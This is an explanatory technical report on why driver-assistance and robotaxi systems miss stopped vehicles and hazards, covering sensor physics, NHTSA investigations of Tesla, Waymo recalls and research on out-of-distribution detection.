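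Event cameras are also at a disadvantage with a parked vehicle straight ahead, because its image grows slowly at first. If an event camera with 10 pixels per degree approaches a parked car 1.8 metres wide at 100 kilometres an hour, the car's image widens by about 3 pixels a second from 100 metres away and about 70 from 20 metres away. The car's edges therefore trigger few events at the distance where braking should begin. A flashing lamp would trigger many, but these might either help locate the vehicle or obscure its edges.

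When its event camera records few events, the hybrid system relies on its ordinary camera and can make the same mistakes as that camera alone. Gehrig and Scaramuzza show examples in which events revealed poorly lit cars and pedestrians that the ordinary camera's frames had missed, but the examples do not show how often this happens. Their method needs about 10,000 times less computation than competing methods, but so far it runs only 3.7 times faster.

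Later work has mostly extended the idea to other uses. *EPCNet* combines the two kinds of camera for monitoring, and *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor*, a review, still describes collision avoidance as something that could benefit. One driving-related study in the review used simulated events that software had generated from ordinary video. Real sensors can perform less well. *Experimental Comparison between Event and Global Shutter Cameras* tested event cameras on markers attached to a spinning disk because its researchers had found the cameras worse in practice than they expected.

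### Why a radar-equipped car can hit a parked fire truck

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in Culver City, California, on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A fire truck with its emergency lights on was parked diagonally across the lane. The vehicle in front moved aside 3 to 4 seconds before the crash. Autopilot no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated from 21 miles an hour towards the driver's chosen speed of 80. The Tesla hit the truck at 31 miles an hour.

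The Tesla had both a camera and radar. Its collision warning sounded only 0.49 seconds before impact, when the truck was less than 7 metres away, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. According to *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, Tesla told investigators that the braking system required the radar and the camera to agree, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. The camera's data were not available to the investigators, but the crash happened in daylight, so darkness was not the cause.

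Radar has particular trouble with stationary objects. It measures an object's closing speed v from the change in the frequency of the echo:

change in frequency = 2v ÷ wavelength

Car radars commonly use a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres. If a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, a truck ahead moving at 80 shifts the frequency of the radar's echo by about 2,900 hertz. A parked truck, a road sign, a bridge and a guard rail all shift it by about 14,300 hertz, because the car approaches them all at the same speed. The radar can distinguish the moving truck by its speed, but it must use position to separate the parked truck from the other stationary objects.

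Many radars measure position too coarsely to do this. At 100 metres, a beam 4 degrees wide covers about 7 metres, about the width of two lanes. If a radar also measures height poorly, it is hard to determine whether an object is on the road or above it. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a trade magazine, attributed radar's difficulty in distinguishing objects to its limited resolution.

Radar also adds to the problem by raising false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 10,000 harmless stationary objects for every vehicle stopped in its lane. If its radar mistakes 1% of them for obstacles, the car will brake unnecessarily 100 times for each real emergency. In a 2016 post reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, Tesla explained that the curved metal base of a discarded soda can may appear on radar as a large obstacle.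 Overhead signs caused similar errors where the road rose or dipped.

Many manufacturers therefore programmed cruise control to ignore stationary objects. The Dodge manual *Understanding the Features of Your Vehicle* (ManualsLib) warns that the system will not react when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle, as happened in Culver City. Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor* gives a similar warning about stationary vehicles.

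A camera can help reject false alarms, but how much it helps depends on how the software combines it with the radar. The next example also uses invented numbers and assumes the camera and radar make mistakes independently.

| Rule for braking | Stopped vehicles missed | False alarms from harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects an obstacle | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Radar detects an obstacle | 5% | 1 in 100 |
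| Both detect an obstacle | 6.9% | 1 in a million |
| Either detects an obstacle | 0.1% | about 1 in 100 |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree before braking nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses more stopped vehicles than the camera would alone. Adding radar under this rule would therefore make a failure like the one in Culver City more likely. Braking when either sensor detects something would miss very few vehicles, but false alarms would make the car intolerable to drive.

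Better processing can reduce the problem. Cvijetic's *Perceiving with Confidence* describes a network from the chipmaker Nvidia that learned to distinguish different kinds of stationary object in radar signals. Newer radars also measure height. But a network that interprets radar signals can also receive inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the question about training data applies to radar too.

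### Autopilot and emergency scenes

The Culver City crash was the earliest of 11 that led the regulator NHTSA to investigate Autopilot in August 2021. The investigation covered about 765,000 Teslas. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow.

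Tesla fitted radar to all its cars from October 2014 and stopped using it in North America only in 2021. Most of the cars in these crashes must therefore have had radar, which is evidence that adding it would not have been enough to prevent them.

By June 2022, NHTSA had dropped one crash, in which the parked vehicle had no lights on, and added six, leaving 16. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that collision warnings activated just before impact in most of these crashes and that automatic braking intervened in about half. The systems had evidently detected something in most cases, but too late. Earlier detection might have required a better sensor, a better network or a rule that demanded less certainty before braking, and these findings do not show which.

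Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 2 and 5 seconds before impact. The cars had registered hands on the steering wheel in all 11, but a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars to change the software meant to keep drivers attentive, without adding a sensor. The update made alerts more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

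When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, including 13 fatal ones. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible before impact. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them and for less than 2 seconds in only 8. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

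NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined wide freedom of use with weak checks on drivers' attention, which created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. This explains why drivers did not prevent the crashes, but not why the cars failed to brake in time. Crashes in which the driver reacted little or not at all involved every version of Tesla's hardware. The agency did not compare crash rates between versions, so one could still have been much safer than another.

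The crashes continued after the recall. In June 2024, a Tesla hit a parked police car with its emergency lights on in Fullerton, California, and an officer jumped out of the way. The driver admitted using a phone while the car was in self-driving mode, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). Police did not confirm which system, if any, was active. NHTSA had already opened an inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough.

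A similar crash happened in Fairfield, California, late on 13 October 2026. Police had closed four lanes of a freeway with flares and cones after a fatal accident. A Tesla entered the closure at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026).

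As of the last report, the crash was still under investigation, and nobody had independently confirmed that Full Self-Driving was active at impact. Digital Trends (2026) notes that police had not released the car's model or software version, and that its data logs could show what the system was doing. The logs might also show whether it detected the patrol car. Until more is known, the Fairfield crash is weak evidence about cameras, because the system may have been off.

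Nine days later, another Tesla killed a pedestrian crossing the same interstate in Vallejo at night. The driver said the car was driving itself. Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports that video showed the car braking and veering left before impact. The driver or the system must therefore have noticed the man. At about 70 miles an hour, the Tesla was covering 31 metres every second. The police account does not establish how early he could have been detected, so it is unclear whether better sensors could have saved him.

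### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a more controlled comparison in January 2025. To test automatic emergency braking, researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 miles an hour towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the dummy's clothing and the lighting at the crossing.

Zino (2025) reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit a dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips. According to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*, reflective strips also caused the Forester's only collision, which happened under weak street lighting after the car had slowed by more than 80%.

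The Honda and the Mazda each combine a forward camera with radar, while the Forester's EyeSight system uses two forward cameras. The cars that failed were therefore the ones with radar. The strips reflect headlight beams back towards the car but should have little effect on radio waves, so the radar probably received a similar echo from the dummy whatever it wore. If so, the two systems did not brake on radar alone when the camera failed to identify a person.

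Two cameras can also measure distance without identifying the object:

distance = focal length × separation ÷ shift

The shift is the difference, in pixels, between the object's positions in the two pictures. If the cameras are 35 centimetres apart and their focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, an object that shifts by 10 pixels is 35 metres away, whether it is a person, a cone or something the network has never learned to recognise. This may help explain the Forester's success, but the three companies also use different networks and braking rules.

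The Forester also earned the highest rating for avoiding pedestrians at night, and the CR-V earned the "advanced" rating, according to Carrier Management (2025). In a separate 2024 test of braking for other vehicles, IIHS rated the Forester good, the CR-V acceptable and the CX-5 poor. Subaru may simply have built a better system. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes on real roads by 27% overall but has a negligible effect in the dark.

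### Waymo's failures with more sensors

Recalls at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, show that cars can fail for several reasons other than missing information. The recalled fifth-generation cars each have lidar, radar and more than two dozen cameras, so they should rarely fail if missing information is the main cause of failures.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 and said the cars had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. In 2025, it issued another recall after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Sensors can miss a chain because it is thin, but software might also detect it and classify it as unimportant.

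Later in 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. In some cases a car slowed or stopped, then moved off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software update in August had changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and that the system sometimes concluded the taxi was blocking the bus and should get out of the way. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions. The last citation came on 14 November, while Waymo was still installing the repair across its 3,067 affected cars.

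In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood.

Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones 13 times that April and May. They drove past ramp-closure signs six times in Phoenix and between cones seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blames a failure to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The recall was the company's second in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

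| Failure | Where it most likely arose |
|---|---|
| Towed pickup | Detected, but its motion misunderstood |
| Gates and chains | Unclear |
| School buses | Detected, then handled badly |
| Flooded road | Detected, then handled badly |
| Construction zones | Misunderstood, handled badly or both |

None of these cases clearly involves an object that every sensor missed, and Waymo fixed most of them with software. But a list of recalls leaves out the crashes that lidar and radar prevented, so it is not evidence that the extra sensors are unnecessary. If those sensors prevented most detection failures, the remaining failures would tend to be mistakes in understanding and planning.

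Such cars still have trouble with emergency scenes. In a July 2026 letter to their developers, the head of NHTSA complained of cars ignoring flashing lights, driving into active emergency scenes, and blocking ambulances and firefighters (NHTSA, 2026). The agency demanded that developers fix the problem and rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) noted that NHTSA's letter named no companies or specific incidents. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) considered Waymo the obvious target because it ran driverless cars in 11 US cities. The letter did not distinguish failures to detect the signals from failures to act on them. Lidar can measure the shape of a fire engine accurately, but the driving software must also determine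 that the car should stay out of the firefighters' way.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In a 2016 post, Tesla argued that radar could become a primary sensor and trigger braking even when the camera had missed an object. The system would brake fully only if it was about 99.99% certain of a collision. The company planned to learn where harmless signs and bridges were by recording the places its cars drove past safely.

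Elon Musk has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe. When radar or lidar disagrees with a camera, the software must choose which sensor to rely on, and a wrong choice can cause a crash or needless braking. He also argues that people drive mainly by sight, so cameras and a good enough network should be enough. Using only cameras also makes each car cheaper and lets engineers concentrate on one kind of data.

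The argument about conflicting signals has some merit. Culver City shows what can happen when a system waits for two sensors to agree. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, and David Zuby of IIHS have also warned that combining cameras with radar is not fail-safe, according to Carrier Management.

Critics reply that a disagreement is useful information, because it reveals that at least one sensor is wrong. A camera-only system can make the same mistake without any sign of trouble. Software also does not have to pick one sensor permanently. It can weigh each signal by its reliability:

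new odds = old odds × weight of camera signal × weight of other signal

Each weight is the chance of getting that signal with an obstacle present, divided by the chance of getting it with the lane clear. In the earlier invented example, the camera misses 2% of stopped vehicles, so a camera reading of "nothing there" has a weight of about 0.02. Radar detects 95% of them and gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects, so its alarm has a weight of 95. If only 1 suspicious object in 10,000 is a vehicle in the lane, the odds of a vehicle when the radar gives an alarm and the camera detects nothing are about 1 in 5,000, so ignoring the radar is reasonable.

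Suppose instead that lidar detects 99% of stopped vehicles and gives a false alarm for only one in a million harmless objects. Its alarm has a weight of 990,000, and the same calculation gives odds of about 2 to 1 that the vehicle is real. If the software also accounts for a flashing lamp that makes the camera miss half of all vehicles, the odds rise to about 50 to 1. Musk's objection is therefore much stronger against a coarse, error-prone radar than against a precise lidar. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently and that engineers know their error rates. Both assumptions are hardest to ensure in unusual conditions.

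The comparison with people is less persuasive, because human drivers show only that sight can be enough when a human brain interprets it. Tesla still has to show that its own cameras and network can do the job. People also crash at night and in fog, where a car with other sensors might do better. Gehrig and Scaramuzza favour combining sensors, and the University of Zurich's *Two Cameras Plus AI* (2024) describes lidar as a possible addition to their two cameras.

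Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 was a rough experiment. Drivers later complained that their cars braked for no reason, a problem Tesla had associated with radar. Complaints peaked at 314 in early 2022 and fell to 19 in 2025, according to Basenor's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* (2026). Basenor sells Tesla accessories, so it is not an ideal source, and people may have stopped reporting the problem. If the figures are right, removing radar may have caused some false braking at first, but Tesla then reduced it through software without restoring radar.

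### Why crash counts do not settle the dispute

Comparing the crash records of Tesla and Waymo does not isolate the effect of lidar, because the companies also differ in their networks, their maps, the roads they use and whether a person supervises. For example, Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads, while a Tesla owner can switch on driver assistance almost anywhere.

A system that detects more hazards can still crash more often if its drivers are less careful. Suppose a camera-only system misses 20 hazards per million kilometres and its cautious drivers catch 95% of them, leaving one crash, while a system with lidar misses only 5. If drivers trust the lidar system more and catch only 70% of its misses, 1.5 crashes remain.

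The counts are also incomplete. Tesla mostly receives automatic crash reports when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Some other manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes. The agency therefore looked at whether each crash had been avoidable instead of ranking companies by their number of reports.

A company with a full set of sensors could make a fairer comparison by training one system on all its recorded data and another on the camera data alone, with the same effort and computing power. It could then run both on the same recorded drives and count missed obstacles and false alarms. Recorded drives cannot fully show what would have happened after a different decision, but they would keep the driver, the road and the weather the same.

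## Whether a system can tell that it is seeing badly

A third view of these failures assumes that every camera and every trained network will fail at some point. On this view, the harm comes when a car keeps driving at full speed after its cameras have stopped producing a usable picture. A driver facing low sun slows down, and a car could do the same, or warn the person behind the wheel, if its software could recognise that the picture had become unreliable.

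An object detector cannot tell by itself that it is seeing badly. It may output the same list, with no vehicles on it, for an empty road and for a road behind heavy glare. If it misses a police car completely, it draws no box, so there is no low confidence score to act on. Another part of the software has to judge the image as a whole. Researchers study a general version of this task as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and in a driving system the degradation detection component handles it.

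### Two ways to score a picture

The simplest OOD score is the largest softmax probability, which is also used as the classifier's confidence. The software accepts the picture if the score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. As a made-up example, suppose a network can label images only as cars, trucks or buses, and the threshold is 0.6.

| Picture | Output for car | Output for truck | Output for bus | Largest softmax probability | Result |
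|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in clear daylight | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | Accepted as a car |
| The same car in glare | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Rejected |
| Fallen tree | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.37 | Rejected |
| Shipping container on the road | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.98 | Accepted as a truck |

With three classes the score can never fall below a third, so the fallen tree's 0.37 is close to the lowest possible.

The container example shows the weakness of this score. Softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs, so outputs of −5, −9 and −10 would also give 0.98. The score measures how far the best answer is ahead of the others, so it can be high for a picture that resembles a truck much more than a car but doesn't closely resemble either.

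Other methods use the network's features, the internal numbers from which it calculates its outputs. One, KNN, measures how far a picture's features are from those of the most similar training pictures. Suppose one feature responds to wheels and another to flat metal sides, and the trucks in the training pictures all lie within about 1 unit of the point (6, 8). The container has no wheels and a lot of flat metal, so it lies at (0, 9), about 6 units from the typical truck. KNN would therefore reject it, even though its softmax score was 0.98.

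Feature-based methods have become very good at detecting unfamiliar objects. Baek and colleagues describe the best results on that task as nearly perfect.

### Familiar objects in bad photographs

A police car in glare is a familiar object in a bad picture, which is a different problem from an unfamiliar object. Baek and colleagues (2024) tested several out-of-distribution (OOD) scores with a small network, EfficientNet-B0, on ImageNet-ES, their set of photographs of images displayed on a screen. The scores clearly separated ordinary pictures from pictures of textures, which belong to none of the network's classes. But the scores for photographs of familiar objects taken with different camera settings were scattered across the whole range from familiar to unfamiliar.

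A good score should produce some scatter, because the network still recognised many of these objects and failed on others. The researchers therefore also used a definition by Averly and Chao, under which a detector should accept the pictures that the network gets right and reject those it gets wrong. This suits a car better than the usual definition, because a warning about a dim picture is a false alarm if the network classifies it correctly.

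By this test, ViM, one of the newer feature-based methods, still gave similar scores to many right and wrong answers. The older softmax score separated them better. Baek and colleagues also compared average scores across 54 combinations of camera setting and room lighting. The softmax score and a refinement of it called ODIN mostly rose and fell with the network's accuracy, as they should. ViM's score rose steeply as accuracy approached zero, so the method accepted many pictures that the camera settings had ruined.

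This fault would be dangerous in a car, because the check would pass pictures in which the camera had recorded almost nothing useful. The researchers attribute ViM's errors to a failure to recognise features that appear in bad photographs but not in the training pictures. A nearly black frame may also have too few features of any kind to look unusual, though that is a guess.

ViM was the best of the methods tested on five collections of unfamiliar objects. No method did well on both unfamiliar objects and bad photographs, and Baek and colleagues suspect that years of work on unfamiliar objects have made OOD detectors worse at handling bad photographs. A car has to deal with both glare and shipping containers. It could run a separate check for each problem and reject any picture that failed either, but it would get the false alarms from both checks.

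In a second comparison, from the follow-up study of Lens, Baek and colleagues used different scores to choose among 27 shots of each scene and counted how often the network then named the object correctly.

| Score that chose the shot | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 53.4% | 60.6% | 81.3% | 74.8% |
| KNN | 53.2% | 60.6% | 81.5% | 74.8% |
| ReAct | 53.2% | 60.1% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
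| ASH | 47.2% | 55.9% | 61.2% | 3.2% |
| Largest softmax probability | 73.8% | 77.8% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| None (one good fixed setting) | 54.1% | 61.2% | 81.5% | 74.8% |

Plain confidence was better for every network, by an average of 20.7 points. ASH did very badly with DeiT, which inflates that average, but the lead is still about 14 points without ASH. ViM, KNN and ReAct did no better than a single well-chosen setting, so they were little help in telling good photographs of familiar objects from bad ones.

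Both studies come from the same laboratory and use the same set of photographs. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the Lens experiment with another camera, choosing by confidence was no better than auto exposure. Lens also has an easier task than a warning system in a car. It only has to rank several shots of the same scene, so it doesn't matter whether the best one has a confidence score of 0.5 or 0.9. A warning system has a single view of the road and must decide whether 0.5 is good enough.

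### Confident errors

A confidence threshold cannot catch a mistake that the network makes with high confidence unless it also rejects many correct answers. In the experiments with rotated vehicles, for example, a network called a fire truck a "fireboat" with a confidence score of 0.98. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem, especially with poorly calibrated networks. A network is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct.

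Developers can improve calibration after training by dividing all the outputs by a constant before converting them to scores. With a constant of 2, the container's score in the table falls from 0.98 to 0.82. But the score for the clear picture of a car also falls to 0.82, so the software is no better at telling the two apart. Developers choose the constant using a particular collection of pictures, so scores that are accurate on average for clear days may be far too high in fog.

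### What the learnability theorems prove

Could a better algorithm solve the problem in general? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, took up this question, extending their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their setting, an algorithm sees only labelled examples of familiar classes. It must then name the class of each familiar input and reject everything else. Its overall error is

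error = (1 − α) × error on familiar inputs + α × error on unfamiliar inputs

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on unfamiliar inputs. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its family of models can achieve as the number of training examples grows. The algorithm must manage this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, although it never sees an unfamiliar one in training.

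If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same, no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can always learn the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 10% of pictures of known vehicles are dark smudges, and that a system's error is the average of the share of known vehicles it rejects and the share of unfamiliar objects it accepts. In one country, unfamiliar objects never look like smudges, so rejecting smudges adds 5 percentage points of error and catches no unfamiliar objects. In another, all unfamiliar objects look like smudges, so accepting smudges produces 45 points more error than rejecting them. The training pictures are the same in both countries because they contain no unfamiliar objects. No rule is best in both countries, and more training pictures of the same kind would not show which rule to use.

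Fang and colleagues prove that learning to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones can be impossible even when the two never look the same. For fully connected networks, a standard type, they show that learning is possible in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A finite number would help because, with enough examples, the algorithm eventually sees every familiar input and can reject everything else. Digital pictures meet this condition, but it is of little practical help because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 to the power of 150,528 possible versions.

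The positive results require more assumptions about the inputs. If the familiar data can come from only a finite number of distributions, Fang and colleagues give an exact condition under which detection can be learned. Roughly, the family of models must contain one rule that is close to the best possible on familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input. They also show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from the training pictures in both content and style. A network trained on road scenes could therefore learn to reject medical scans, but it is much less clear that it could learn to reject an unfamiliar vehicle on an ordinary road. They advise designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

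*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the earlier negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform guarantee of learning. Roughly, a uniform guarantee gives one number of training examples that is enough in every case, whereas a non-uniform guarantee lets the number depend on the case. The paper also supplies algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. With only a non-uniform guarantee, a carmaker might still not know in advance how many examples its own case requires.

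These theorems have limited bearing on glare. They define an unfamiliar input as one from a class missing in training, but a police car in glare is still a car. They also assume that the algorithm has no examples of what it must reject, but a carmaker can record glare by driving toward the sun and then label the footage, which makes detecting glare an ordinary classification task.

Such a classifier would still fail on any frame where thick fog looked exactly like the side of a white truck, though a few seconds of video would usually be enough to tell them apart.

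### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. The agency had identified four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

NHTSA first described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, such as fog. By March 2026, it had narrowed its concern to whether the car could recognise that its vision was impaired, alleging that the degradation detection system failed "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

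NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles that have the system, whether or not it has malfunctioned. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death, and the agency planned to examine six more incidents. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that NHTSA usually completes such an analysis within 18 months, as the last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall.

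NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. It would not necessarily have prevented them, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds. NHTSA is concerned that the system may fail to detect poor visibility even with the update.

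The nine crashes do not show how often the degradation detection fails. NHTSA selected them because something went wrong, and the public documents do not give the number of times the system detected fog and the driver took over safely. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

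In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing figures, including the distance driven each month in each driving mode. The agency also treated the degradation detection as a trained classifier. For two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requested the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the threshold, and the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. If the training set contained few examples of dust, the failure to detect dust would be another case of a network doing badly on inputs unlike its training data.

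False alarms limit how sensitive such a classifier can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's cameras are unusable for 1 minute in every 1,000, and that the classifier catches 95% of the bad minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The driver gets about ten false warnings for each real one, and may stop paying attention to them. NHTSA asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses.

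It also asks about a change in 2024, when the "FSD Degraded" alert went from red to yellow and lost its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen is more likely to miss it.

Even a correct warning can come too late. NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and then to alert the driver. Suppose recognition takes 2 seconds, the alert another second, and the driver's reaction 2 more. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 140 metres before braking begins and needs roughly another 45 to stop. Unless it had already slowed by itself, it would hit a vehicle standing 150 metres beyond the point where the fog first became visible.

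How the driver reacts depends partly on what the driver expects. The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, with questions about whether each is accurate and whether it implies more ability than the system has. One is Tesla's claim that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to take over in a whiteout.

### "Radar Saves Us"

In its July letter, NHTSA asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had provided earlier in the investigation. The agency writes that it appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA requests related internal messages, technical reports and test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

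Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) acknowledges that the contents of the Tesla document are not public. The title "Radar Saves Us" does not show what Tesla tested or found, so the document is not yet evidence for or against a camera-only car.

A week before the 12 August deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer this request and seven others, and NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026, no answer about the document and no outcome of the investigation had become public. Digital Trends' October overview, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), lists the case without a result.

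The public may never see the full answer. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response, so the agency published no version of it. Tesla made a similar request for its presentation on direct photon counting.

### Whether the camera or the software is at fault

Supporters of better cameras can point out that these failures start with glare, fog or dust. If the camera had recorded the vehicle ahead clearly, the driver would not have needed a warning. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility is compatible with this argument because it excludes conditions that the car can clear. According to a footnote, exposure compensation may also deal with light shining into the camera.

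The alleged defect is a failure to judge the quality of the image, which is a task for software and can be much easier than finding a vehicle hidden by glare. A program can count saturated pixels or measure a loss of contrast without knowing what is behind the glare. It also needs some understanding of the scene, because saturation that is harmless in the sky can be dangerous over the lane ahead.

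The crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle are especially hard to explain by the camera alone. The system must have detected the vehicle before losing it, so earlier frames contained enough information. Vehicles do not vanish from a lane, so if one disappears from the list of objects while the picture is losing contrast, there is good reason for the software to treat the picture as unreliable and slow the car, even if no later frame shows the vehicle.

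Hardware can also help a car detect that its cameras are failing, since a second sensor's readings may conflict with theirs. A camera with more dynamic range would produce fewer bad pictures, but the software would still need to identify them.

The six crashes that Tesla's update would apparently not have affected could be more useful for finding the cause than the three it might have affected. If the recordings from those six are visibly washed out, the classifier needed better training or a lower threshold. If they look normal and the vehicle is missing from the list of objects, the detector failed and a visibility check would not have helped. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the video.
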